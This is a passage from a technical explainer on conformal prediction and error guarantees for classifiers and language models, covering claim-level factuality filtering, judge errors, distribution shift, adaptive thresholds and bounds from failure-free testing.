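Results were better on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. At the 95% target, 51.2% of GPT-6 Luna's answers were non-empty, and 95.6% of those were fully supported. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 60.2% and 94.6%.

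All of these numbers are rough because Rehman and Yeh used only 60 questions per data set, which they selected partly because Wikipedia contained evidence for the answers. They split the same 60 outputs into 30 calibration and 30 test cases 100 times, so the repetitions add no new questions. The 89.1% in the table depends on about ten answers, or 17% of the 60. At the 95% target, k is 30 and the threshold is the highest recorded score in the calibration set, so a single unsupported claim with a high score can leave most of the answers empty. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several pieces of evidence, raising the target from 92.5% to 95% moved the threshold from the 29th score to the 30th and cut GPT-6 Luna's share of non-empty answers from 67.3% to 36.5%.

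A more serious limit is that the same model family wrote the answers, split them into claims and checked them. If GPT-6 Luna misreads a passage when it writes an answer, it may well make the same mistake when it checks the answer. Rehman and Yeh don't discuss this among the study's limitations.

### True but useless answers

Leaving out empty answers isn't enough to measure usefulness. "Marie Curie was a scientist" is non-empty and true, but it doesn't help someone who asked when she died. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, propose four measures to report alongside the usual success rate:

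- The non-empty rate is the share of answers with at least one claim left.
- Non-vacuous empirical factuality is the share of non-empty answers in which every claim is supported. Despite its name, it gives full marks to the sentence about Curie.
- Sufficient correctness is the share of answers that contain enough correct information to work out what the user asked.
- Conditional sufficient correctness is the same share among questions for which the unfiltered answer was already sufficient. It separates the damage done by the filter from the failings of the model.

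Sufficiency can be hard to judge. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 had to simplify i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. It wrongly simplified i⁻²⁵ to i and answered 3i. The filter removed the error and everything that followed from it, which left "i + i⁻²⁵ + i". Every remaining step is correct, but the user still has to do the step that GPT-4 got wrong.

Chen and colleagues tested these measures on biographies, mathematics problems and Natural Questions, and gave the model a reference text with the information it needed. At high targets, the filter kept few of the true claims, whichever scoring method they used. Scoring the claims with a larger language model didn't reliably help. At a 95% target, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as one with 32 billion at preserving sufficient answers.

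Small models trained to recognise entailment often did as well as these general language models. On the biographies, one with 184 million parameters matched or beat them. Chen and colleagues describe it as over 100 times more efficient than gpt-oss-20b, one of the larger models they tested, but by their own estimates it uses about 29 times less computation. On the mathematics problems, however, the language models kept more true claims.

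### Support from a reference is not truth

Chen and colleagues had another language model, gpt-5-nano, label the claims. For questions without a known answer, they told it to mark a claim as true if the reference text supported it well. This method can accept a false claim if the reference is wrong or out of date, or reject a true one if the reference is incomplete. gpt-5-nano had also written the reference texts for the mathematics problems, so a "supported" claim there was one that agreed with its own earlier text.

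The mathematics of conformal factuality works with any judge. Mohri and Hashimoto state that the judge can be a panel of experts, crowd workers or an automated fact checker. The method guarantees that, for a share 1 − α of questions, this judge would accept every claim that remains, but whether those claims are true depends on how accurate the judge is.

Suppose that for a share β of all questions, the judge would accept the whole filtered answer although it contains a false claim. Then

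P(no false claim) ≥ 1 − α − β.

With a 90% target and β = 4%, the operator can promise only 86%. A small error rate per claim can produce a large β. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of the remaining claims and each answer has five, β can be as high as 5%.

Lenient errors are harmful because they lower the threshold. In the worked example, suppose the judge had accepted the false claim that scored 0.81, and the answer containing it had no other false claims. That answer's recorded score would be minus infinity, and the threshold, which is the eighth smallest of the nine scores, would be 0.55 instead of 0.62. All three claims about Marie Curie would pass, including the wrong date of death.

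A judge that is too strict doesn't break the guarantee, but it can make the output much less useful. Quach and colleagues prove that their guarantee still holds if the judge is never more lenient than the true standard, for example if it accepts only word-for-word matches. The same is true of conformal factuality, because rejecting more claims can only raise the threshold. But each calibration answer's recorded score is the highest among its rejected claims, so one wrong rejection can raise it a lot. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of true claims and a typical answer has 20 of them, about a third of the calibration answers will contain at least one such error. The threshold may then be so high that most answers have every claim removed.

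Automated checks often accept some wrong outputs and reject some correct ones. To test summaries of news articles, Quach and colleagues measured how many words a summary shared, in order, with one written by a person. This test can reject a good summary that uses different words and accept one that drops the word "not". For X-ray reports, they used a program that extracts 14 labels from each report and required all 14 to match those of a radiologist's report. A report can pass this test and still be wrong about a detail the labels don't cover.

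People also disagree about what counts as supported. Chen and colleagues had two graduate students label 200 claims from the biographies. The students' labels agreed with gpt-5-nano's 76.5% and 77.0% of the time, but with each other only 73.0% of the time. Chen and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model is about as good a judge as a person. But this is not reassuring for a 95% guarantee, because one student must be wrong about each of the 54 claims they disagreed on, so their average error rate is at least 13.5%.

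### Ways to keep more and err less

A better confidence score would let the filter keep more of each answer. A perfect score would rank every true claim above every false one, so the filter could remove the errors without losing any true claims. Rehman and Yeh's score is probably far from this, because it measures how similar a claim is to a passage. "She died in 1934" and "She died in 1935" are almost equally similar to any passage about Curie's death, although only the first is true. A score based on entailment should distinguish them better. But no score can add information that the original answer lacked, because filtering only removes claims.

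The threshold could also vary with the topic. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that if a calibration set covers several subjects, the share of correct answers in any one may be far from the target. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods*, adapt the threshold to the question, building on the conditional-guarantee method described earlier. As with the clinic's patient groups, each topic needs enough labelled answers of its own, and the model's weakest topics get the strictest thresholds and the most empty answers. An operator could instead tell users that the guarantee is lower for hard topics, such as 70% rather than 90%.

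Neither change makes the labels more accurate. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their answers by hand because they had found extensive errors by crowd workers in earlier studies. They also show that a person needs to judge each claim only once, rather than judge every version of the answer that the filter might produce. Even so, 999 calibration answers with 20 claims each would require about 20,000 judgements.

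A cheaper option is to let an automated judge label everything and have people check a sample to estimate β. Suppose experts read 300 filtered answers that the judge accepted in full and find a false claim in six of them (2%). The Clopper–Pearson upper bound at 95% confidence is about 3.9%, so with a 90% target the operator can promise that about 86% of answers are free of false claims. The sample has to come from filtered answers because the claims that remain after filtering have high scores, and the judge may accept false claims more often than usual among those. This is quite likely if the judge and the score come from the same model.

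## What happens to a guarantee when the data change

Every guarantee so far assumes that future cases resemble the calibration cases. Suppose the clinic opens a second branch and uses the same classifier and threshold there. Coverage is still 95% for patients with light skin and 45% for those with dark skin. But patients with dark skin make up 40% of the total at the second branch, compared with 10% at the first, so average coverage falls from 90% to 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 45% = 75%. The lists at the second branch therefore omit the true diagnosis for one patient in four, instead of one in ten.

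A limit on the selective error rate can fail in the same way. In the earlier abstention example, the system diagnosed two thirds of the patients with light skin and got 3% of those diagnoses wrong. It diagnosed 40% of the patients with dark skin and got 35% wrong. Out of 1,000 patients at the second branch, it would diagnose 400 light-skinned patients, with 12 errors, and 160 dark-skinned patients, with 56 errors. The overall error rate would be 68 out of 560 diagnoses, or 12%, when the clinic had promised 5%.

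Separate thresholds for the two groups would have prevented this. If coverage is 90% in each group, it is 90% for any mix of the two, as long as the patients within each group are alike at both branches. A larger calibration set from the first branch would not have helped, and neither would a smaller δ, which only limits the risk of an unlucky draw from that branch's population.

### How exchangeability fails in use

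A new mix of patients is only one of the ways in which the assumption can fail:

- New populations. A new branch, camera or season can change which photographs arrive. Statisticians call this covariate shift if a given photograph would still have the same chance of being a melanoma. In label shift, some diseases become more common but each looks the same as before. A change can also be neither: if pathologists adopt new criteria for melanoma, the correct diagnosis for the same photograph may change.
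- Model updates. If the supplier replaces the classifier, its scores change and the old threshold no longer applies. This is the easiest failure to repair, because the patients are the same. The clinic can run the new model on its 999 calibration cases and compute a new threshold, provided that the supplier didn't train the model on them.
- Users who adapt. Once doctors learn that the system is good at ordinary moles, they may diagnose those themselves and submit only the puzzling lesions.
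- Adversaries. Someone may choose inputs because the system gets them wrong. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested three image classifiers on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that researchers had selected for being hard to classify. With thresholds from ordinary photographs and a 90% target, coverage was 82%, 74% and 65%.
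- Agents. A system that acts on its predictions can alter the cases it meets next.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

The coverage proof requires that each of the 1,000 patients, the 999 in the calibration set and the new one, is equally likely to be the new one. This is no longer true at the second branch, because a patient with dark skin is more likely than one with light skin to have come from there. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) replaces the equal chances with unequal ones. Each patient gets a weight w(x), the frequency of such patients in the new population divided by their frequency in the old one. Here the weight is 0.4/0.1 = 4 for patients with dark skin and 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 for those with light skin.

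The clinic sorts the calibration scores as before, but adds up weights instead of counting cases. The threshold is the score at which the sum reaches 90% of the total weight. The clinic includes the new patient's own weight in the total and assigns it to an infinitely high score, which serves the same purpose as the "+ 1" in the ordinary formula. If 100 of the 999 calibration patients have dark skin, they now carry 400 of about 999 units of weight instead of 100, so the threshold rises and coverage at the second branch is at least 90% again. This is still an average, so coverage could be 98% for one group and 78% for the other.

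Unequal weights make the calibration set less informative. A common measure of its effective size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here gives about 500 cases instead of 999. The lists can also become useless for unfamiliar patients. If a patient's own weight is more than a tenth of the total, the calibration cases hold less than 90% of the weight, so no finite score can serve as the cutoff and the clinic has to list all ten diagnoses. This happens when patients like her are more than about 111 times as common at the second branch as at the first.

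The method also assumes that the shift is a covariate shift, meaning that a given photograph has the same probability of each diagnosis at both branches, and that the clinic knows the weights. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest estimating unknown weights from unlabelled cases, and report correct coverage in an example with few features. One way is to train a second classifier to predict which branch a photograph came from. If it is trained on equal numbers from each branch and gives a photograph an 80% probability of coming from the second, the estimated weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The guarantee then depends on how accurate the estimated weights are.

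### A bound on the coverage lost

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) bounds the loss of coverage without assuming any particular kind of shift. It measures change by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The clinic's two branches are 0.3 apart, because the probability that a patient has dark skin is 0.1 at one and 0.4 at the other.

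Let Z be the calibration cases followed by the new case, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence with calibration case i and the new case swapped. The operator fixes a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance. In the form given by Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, the bound is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ d(Z, Zⁱ), where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ/(1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)

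and d is the total variation distance. If the cases are exchangeable, a swap changes nothing, so every distance is zero and the ordinary guarantee returns.

With equal weights, each swap in the clinic's example gives a distance of 0.3, so the bound guarantees about 60% coverage at the second branch. Actual coverage there is 75%. The bound is lower because it must hold even in the worst case, in which every miss at the first branch involves a patient with dark skin. Coverage would then be 90% at the first branch and exactly 60% at the second.

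The weights are most useful when the data drift gradually. Suppose swapping the new case with one from k cases ago gives a distance of 0.0005k. With 999 equally weighted cases, the bound allows a coverage loss of 25 percentage points. If each case instead counts 1% less than the one after it, the possible loss falls to about 5 points. The effective size of the calibration set is then about 200 cases, so coverage varies more from one calibration set to another. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that fixed weights like these still give at least 1 − α coverage if the data are exchangeable.

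The clinic usually can't compute this bound. As Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, the distances depend on the true answers in the new population, which are missing. The bound explains why recent cases deserve more weight, but the clinic can't use it to promise a specific figure.

Lin and colleagues combine both kinds of weighting for language models. Prompts are too varied to estimate how common each one is, so the researchers first turn each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. A classifier then estimates the weights from these numbers. To avoid listing every answer for an unfamiliar prompt, they replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set. This gives up the exact guarantee of the covariate-shift method and leaves a guarantee of 1 − α minus a loss that depends on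 unknown distances.

One study tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. With an ordinary threshold and a 90% target, every model had some pairs with coverage well below 90%, and several models fell short on more than half of the pairs. Weighting the calibration data raised every model's median coverage and made the prediction sets modestly larger, but some pairs still fell short of the target.

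### Adjusting the threshold after each case

If the clinic learns each true diagnosis soon after making the list, it can correct the threshold as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a method that replaces the fixed target miss rate with a working value αₜ for patient t. After each patient, the method sets

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

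where errₜ is 1 if the list missed the true diagnosis and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working value by 0.0045, which makes later lists longer. A hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore cancels out nine hits, which is the ratio that a 10% miss rate requires.

Adding up the updates for T patients gives

(number of misses)/T = α + (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(γT).

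The working value can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1. Once it reaches 0, the clinic lists every diagnosis, so the next list can't miss and the value rises. Once it reaches 1, the list is empty, so the next one must miss and the value falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and the miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

With a starting value of 0.1 and 1,000 patients, the bound is 0.905/5, or about 18 percentage points above or below the target. A clinic with a 10% target could conclude only that its miss rate is no higher than 28%.

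The same equation gives a tighter limit on how far misses can exceed the target. The excess is proportional to the fall in the working value, which starts at 0.1 and can fall by at most 0.105. The number of misses is therefore never more than 0.105/0.005 = 21 above 10% of the patients. This limits the miss rate to 12.1% after 1,000 patients but allows 31% after 100, so the guarantee is still weak at the start.

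This derivation involves no randomness, so it holds for any sequence of patients, even one that an adversary chooses. But it requires every patient's true diagnosis, and clinics don't usually biopsy lesions that look harmless. The guarantee also doesn't apply to any particular patient or month. After a long run of easy cases, the working value may have climbed to 0.5. If hard cases then arrive, the clinic must miss at least 89 diagnoses before the value returns to 0.1. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it only concerns average coverage over the stream of data.

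The clinic can meet this guarantee, like the marginal one, without looking at the photographs. If it replaces the ten-sided die with a fixed rota that lists all ten diagnoses for nine patients in a row and none for the tenth, its miss rate is exactly 10% in every block of ten patients. The adaptive method can't guarantee a rate that close to the target. It is more useful than the rota only if its scores are informative, which the guarantee doesn't ensure.

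### Language models on new data

Kotte compared fixed and adaptive confidence thresholds for language models that may decline to answer. Adapting helped when the data changed gradually. In 25 tests that followed the order of the data, such as news articles by date, fixed thresholds exceeded their target error rate 15 times, while adaptive thresholds did so once.

Both fixed and adaptive thresholds usually failed when the data changed more. Kotte calibrated models on one data set and tested them on another in 16 combinations, for example moving from quiz questions to real Google queries. The target error rate was 10%, but the base error rates on the new data ranged from 40% to 84%. Fixed thresholds exceeded the target in 14 of the 16 tests, and adaptive thresholds also exceeded it in 14 at each of seven step sizes. Even with a perfect confidence score, a system would have had to decline between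 33% and 82% of the questions to meet the target (the abstention floor). The adaptive runs that met it declined at least 75%.

The adaptive figures need some caution because the update formula printed in Kotte's paper is backwards for a system that answers when its confidence is above the threshold. The formula raises the threshold when there are too few errors and lowers it when there are too many. This may be a misprint, since the method worked well on gradual changes. The results for fixed thresholds don't depend on the formula.

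Kotte also tested a monitor that receives the correct answer to every question, including those the system declined. It broke the target in none of the 16 tests, partly because it lets the system answer only when the evidence so far certifies the target. On data where the target was achievable, it let the system answer 65% to 97% of the questions. The paper's main text reports no violations in the 16 tests, though the abstract describes this result as certifying "0/16", which sounds like a failure.

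The guarantee requires feedback on every question, including those the system declines. Kotte proves that if the system receives feedback only on the questions it answers, no procedure that ever answers can guarantee the target under every possible shift. A system that declines a type of question gets no evidence about whether it could now answer such questions safely. Most deployed systems lack this evidence because people seldom check the answers to declined questions.

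#### Changed claims and planted errors

Chen and colleagues calibrated the claim filter from the previous section on Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled claims from GPT-4, then used it on answers written by Qwen3-4B. At high targets, the share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, and on mathematics problems the drop was large. With some scores based on entailment, the filter still met the target, but it did so by removing many more true claims, and the result wasn't consistent across other models. An operator who replaces the model that writes the answers therefore needs new calibration answers from the new model.

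In a second test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones written by gpt-5-nano. The success rate fell sharply as the share rose, partly because one surviving false claim spoils a whole answer. Suppose a filter catches 95% of false claims and an answer has 20 claims, all true. Replacing 10% of them adds two false claims, and the filter catches both about 90% of the time. Replacing half adds ten, and the filter catches all of them only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues also made the test deliberately severe by keeping only false claims that the language model judged it might have written itself.

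They then planted false claims in the calibration answers too. When 25% were planted in the test answers, planting 10% in the calibration answers was not enough to restore the target. Planting 25% or more was enough, but the filter then left many more answers empty. The operator would also have to know in advance how many such claims to expect.

### Good averages and uncovered classes

In the clinic's example, average coverage falls noticeably at the second branch. Shift can also ruin coverage for some classes while the average stays close to the target. Sharma and Dutta calibrated CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, three families of models that match pictures to text descriptions, on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, then tested them on sketches of the same kinds of object. With a 90% target, average coverage was about 86% for all three families, but each had at least one class with zero coverage.

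Some of the 1,000 classes will measure low by chance, so Sharma and Dutta calculated how much variation to expect from chance alone. With 50 sketches per class, almost no class with a true coverage of 90% would measure below 70%, but 10% to 12% of classes did in the test. This was not visible in the average coverage because the lists nearly always contained the right class when the model's top answer was correct (97% to 99% of the time), but only 65% to 75% of the time when it was wrong. Classes that the model usually got wrong therefore had very low coverage.

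Nothing that they measured on the photographs identified these classes in advance. For CLIP, the correlation between a class's coverage on sketches and the model's accuracy on sketches of that class was 0.70. With its accuracy on photographs of that class, the correlation was only 0.14. The obvious repairs didn't help the worst class either. These are the results for CLIP on sketches:

| Method | Average coverage | Coverage of the worst class | Average set size |
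|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold from photographs | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| A threshold for each class, from photographs | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| Shared thresholds for similar classes, from photographs | 83.0% | 0% | 29.6 |
| Scores realigned with unlabelled sketches | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
| A threshold for each class, from labelled sketches | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

The fourth method almost restored average coverage, so an operator who watched only the average would think the problem was solved. A much stricter target of 99.9% didn't solve it either. CLIP's worst class had only 31% coverage, even with an average of 453 classes in each set. Larger models were more accurate on sketches, but about as many classes had coverage below 70%.

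*Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) reports a similar pattern for skin lesions. On one collection of images, a method kept its average coverage, but the least-covered diagnosis fell short of its target for three of the models tested. When the images changed from dermoscopy, in which the doctor uses a magnifying instrument, to ordinary clinical photographs, two of the methods returned nearly all five possible diagnoses for each patient. According to the paper, a new threshold can't separate diagnoses that the underlying model doesn't distinguish.

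### Why unlabelled data are not enough

The second branch may have thousands of new photographs before it has any confirmed diagnoses. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that no number of unlabelled cases is enough to determine a useful threshold for each class unless the operator assumes something about the kind of shift.

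Suppose some of the new photographs show pale lesions, to which the classifier gives a low probability of melanoma. These lesions could all be harmless or all be melanomas, and the photographs would be identical either way. A method that has no diagnoses for them must therefore treat them the same in both cases. To guarantee coverage for melanoma in the second case, it has to list melanoma for many of the pale lesions, and those entries are useless if the lesions are harmless. More photographs without diagnoses would give a more precise estimate of how common pale lesions are, but would not show whether they are melanomas.

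If the clinic assumes covariate shift, it can resolve the ambiguity by using the first branch's records to estimate how often such lesions are melanomas. If it instead assumes label shift, meaning that each disease looks the same at both branches, the first branch's separate threshold for each diagnosis remains valid. The clinic can't confirm either assumption from photographs alone.

Han and colleagues also measured how well separate thresholds from the old data worked after real changes. The target was 90%:

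| Change | Average coverage, one threshold | Worst class, one threshold | Worst class, separate thresholds | Average set size, one → separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions performed by new people | 88.1% | 69.9% | 77.2% | 3.9 → 4.7 |
| Human actions from another data set | 50.1% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.7 → 0.8 |
| Clip art to photographs | 98.1% | 19.2% | 86.4% | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| Sketches to photographs | 97.2% | 45.6% | 61.7% | 4.9 → 13.9 |

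The last two changes raised average coverage well above the target, but in each, one class had coverage below 50%. Separate thresholds worked well for clip art and hardly at all for actions from another data set. In the sketch test, they raised coverage for the worst class, but average coverage among the weakest tenth of classes fell from 86.9% to 78.0%. Han and colleagues found nothing in the old thresholds that an operator could have used to predict which of these results would occur.

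#### How many labels the new population needs

The most dependable repair is to collect confirmed diagnoses at the second branch and recalibrate with them. This works however the branches differ, provided the newly labelled patients are exchangeable with later patients at the second branch. For a single threshold, the minimum number of labelled patients is the same as for any new calibration set.

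A guarantee for every class takes more. Han and colleagues use the binomial calculation for an unlucky calibration set, and divide δ by twice the number of classes K so that all the thresholds are valid at once. Each class then needs at least

log(δ/(2K))/log(1 − α)

labelled cases, rounded up, before it can have a finite threshold. For ten diagnoses with α = δ = 10%, this is 51 cases per diagnosis. If 5% of patients have melanoma, the clinic needs about 1,020 patients on average to find 51 with melanoma, and more for rarer diseases. It could save labels by using ordinary separate thresholds, without the joint guarantee. But in Sharma and Dutta's test, even 15 labelled sketches for each class, 15,000 in all, raised the worst class to only about 53%.

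These minimums only make a finite threshold possible. To bring every threshold close to its ideal value, the number of cases per class must grow in proportion to log K/ε², where ε is the allowed error in the threshold, so halving that error takes four times as many labels. Han and colleagues prove that no method that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can improve on this rate in general.

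An operator can also use new labels to find where the old model fails. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) train a second model on recent labelled cases to identify inputs that the old model is likely to get wrong. The operator can then set separate thresholds for the groups that the second model identifies.

### Systems that change their own data

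Suppose the clinic uses a program to choose whom to invite for screening. After training on data from the first 999 patients, the program invites more people with a high predicted risk of melanoma. The new patients then differ from the calibration patients in a way that depends on the calibration data. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024). In ordinary covariate shift, the new population doesn't depend on which calibration cases the operator happened to draw.

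Reweighting can still work, and it is easier in one respect, because the clinic doesn't have to guess the invitation probabilities if the program records them. If the program used to invite a certain kind of patient with a probability of 10% and now does so with a probability of 40%, patients of that kind get four times the weight. But the weights also have to account for the fact that the program learned its new rule from the calibration patients. If the new patient had swapped places with one of the first 999, the program might have learned a different rule. To find the correct weights, the clinic has to work out the rule that the program would have learned after each such swap.

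After several rounds of learning, the whole order of the cases matters. In principle, the correct weight for each case is the probability that it came last, given the full set of cases but not their order. This probability exists for any joint distribution that the operator can write down, so Prinster and colleagues can make such a general claim. But ten cases have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so practical methods have to use simpler structure or approximations. The operator must also know how the program's choices depended on its earlier data.

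Two papers extend this work from prediction to action. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reweights the calibration data to account for their use in choosing the system's new policy (its rule for acting), so no separate sample is needed. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) aims for a guarantee that holds with high probability while the policy keeps changing in response to past results, but the operator must be able to quantify the shift well enough to compute weights. Both methods still require overlap between the old and new policies, because reweighting old data cannot show the results of actions that the old policy never took.

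Controllers for robots and vehicles face the same problem each time their designers update them. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a threshold calibrated under one policy is not directly valid for the next. It adds a safety margin based on how much the policy change could shift the nonconformity scores. The guarantee then depends on an assumed limit on the effect of an update instead of on exchangeability.

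Other people and machines may react as well. If a self-driving car leaves larger gaps, other drivers may start to cut in. The car's errors in predicting their movements then change, and the larger gaps may no longer be large enough. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) looks for a safety margin that remains adequate after others have adjusted to it. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) reports that a coverage guarantee calibrated on language models answering alone can fail when those models see other agents' answers.

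## Claims that a system is never wrong

All of these guarantees allow some errors, even if the data never change. A supplier may want to promise more and tell the clinic that its system is never wrong. This could mean any of four claims:

- The system made no errors in testing. This claim is about the past, and the test records can settle it.
- The system's error rate is below some figure, such as 0.3%. This claim is about future cases, so it needs a statistical inference and the assumption that those cases will resemble the tested ones.
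- The system never errs when it answers. It may abstain when it is unsure.
- The system never errs. It must answer every question and get every answer right.

No run of correct answers can prove that a system never errs, even if the system may abstain. A test without errors can, however, support an upper limit on the error rate.

### What a clean test record supports

Suppose the classifier diagnoses 1,000 test photographs without an error. If its true error rate is r and the photographs are independent draws from the clinic's patients, the probability of this result is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰. That is 0.004% for an error rate of 1% and 37% for an error rate of 0.1%, so the result is strong evidence against a 1% error rate but very weak evidence against a 0.1% error rate.

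To get an upper limit, the supplier finds the error rate at which n clean tests would have a probability of only δ. Solving (1 − r)ⁿ = δ gives

r = 1 − δ^(1/n).

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound for zero errors. At 95% confidence (δ = 5%), it is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. One thousand clean tests therefore support "below 0.3%" and nothing stronger:

| Clean tests | Limit on the error rate (95% confidence) | Chance of an error in the next 1,000 uses, at that rate |
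|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3% |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million | 0.1% |

Even a low error rate leads to errors if people use the system often enough. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 independent answers is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The formula applies to independent tests of an unchanging system. If the supplier shows the classifier 100 photographs ten times each and the classifier gives the same answer to each photograph every time, the supplier has run only 100 independent tests, and the limit is 3%. A supplier who corrects the program after an error has to start counting again, because the correction may have introduced new errors.

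Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, applied similar reasoning to software that lives depend on. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. In their Bayesian analysis, if an observer with no prior knowledge has watched a program run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. For the same chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to watch the program run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

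Other evidence adds only limited support. If a development method has succeeded in all eight previous projects, the same reasoning gives it a 90% chance of succeeding in the next. Engineers can run several separately written versions of a program side by side, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so engineers can't simply multiply the failure rates to estimate the chance that all the versions fail together. Debugging has diminishing returns. In one command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

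Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the larger system so that its software doesn't have to be as reliable. They cite guidance for the British nuclear industry under which engineers could never assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. About 30,000 tests without a failure would support that figure. IEC 61508, a later safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

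### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

If a chatbot gives no harmful answers to 900 test queries, the zero-failure bound still allows about 300 harmful answers in the next 90,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query. A language model's output is partly random, so a query it usually refuses may produce a harmful answer once in a million attempts. The researchers call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. They measure it for every test query and study how the highest value rises as the number of queries grows.

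Jones and colleagues assume that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the highest elicitation probability expected among those queries. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, gives some reason to expect this pattern. They fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test set. Suppose p is 10⁻⁶ for 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ for 1,000, so that −log₁₀ p falls by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more such steps bring it to about 1.8, so the worst of 100,000 queries should produce a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time.

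They tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the forecast was that accurate 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

The forecast is too low a third of the time, so it can't serve as a guarantee. It also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as those in use, which is false if attackers adapt to the system. A low forecast therefore doesn't show that the system is safe. The method is more useful as a warning, since a high forecast gives the developer a reason to delay release even if the test found no failures.

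### Rare errors and severe errors

A limit on the error rate does not limit how bad the errors are. Suppose two classifiers each misdiagnose 100 of 10,000 patients, an error rate of 1%. Classifier A mistakes one harmless growth for another 99 times and misses one melanoma. Classifier B makes the first kind of error 20 times and misses 80 melanomas.

The clinic can tell A and B apart by giving each error a loss that reflects its severity, say 1 for a missed melanoma and 0.01 for confusing two harmless growths. The average loss is then 0.02% for A and 0.8% for B. If the loss moves in only one direction as the threshold changes, the clinic can use conformal risk control to limit the average loss, though a limit of 0.1% still requires at least 999 calibration cases. The clinic has to use its judgement to set the loss for each error, because data cannot determine it.

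The average loss can be low even when a few outcomes are very bad. If a harmless mistake has a loss of 0.01 and a missed melanoma has a loss of 1, then 1,000 harmless mistakes among 10,000 patients give the same average loss as ten missed melanomas. Tail-risk control instead limits the average loss among the worst-affected cases, known as conditional value at risk. For the worst 0.1% of these patients, it is 0.01 with the harmless mistakes and 1 with the missed melanomas. However, very few calibration cases count towards the estimate. In a calibration set of 999 patients, the worst 0.1% is a single person.

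Tests can put an upper limit on the expected loss only if the worst possible loss is known. After 1,000 tests without any loss, up to 0.3% of future uses may still cause one, so the expected loss per use may be as high as 0.3% of the worst possible loss.

### Learners that abstain or are right

Under a strong assumption, a system can be guaranteed never to err when it answers. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, studied programs that learn from labelled examples and then either give the right answer or say "I don't know". El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) call this perfect selective classification. The learner keeps every rule that fits all of its examples and answers only when those rules agree. If the true rule is among the rules it started with, correctly labelled examples can't eliminate it, so any answer the remaining rules agree on is correct.

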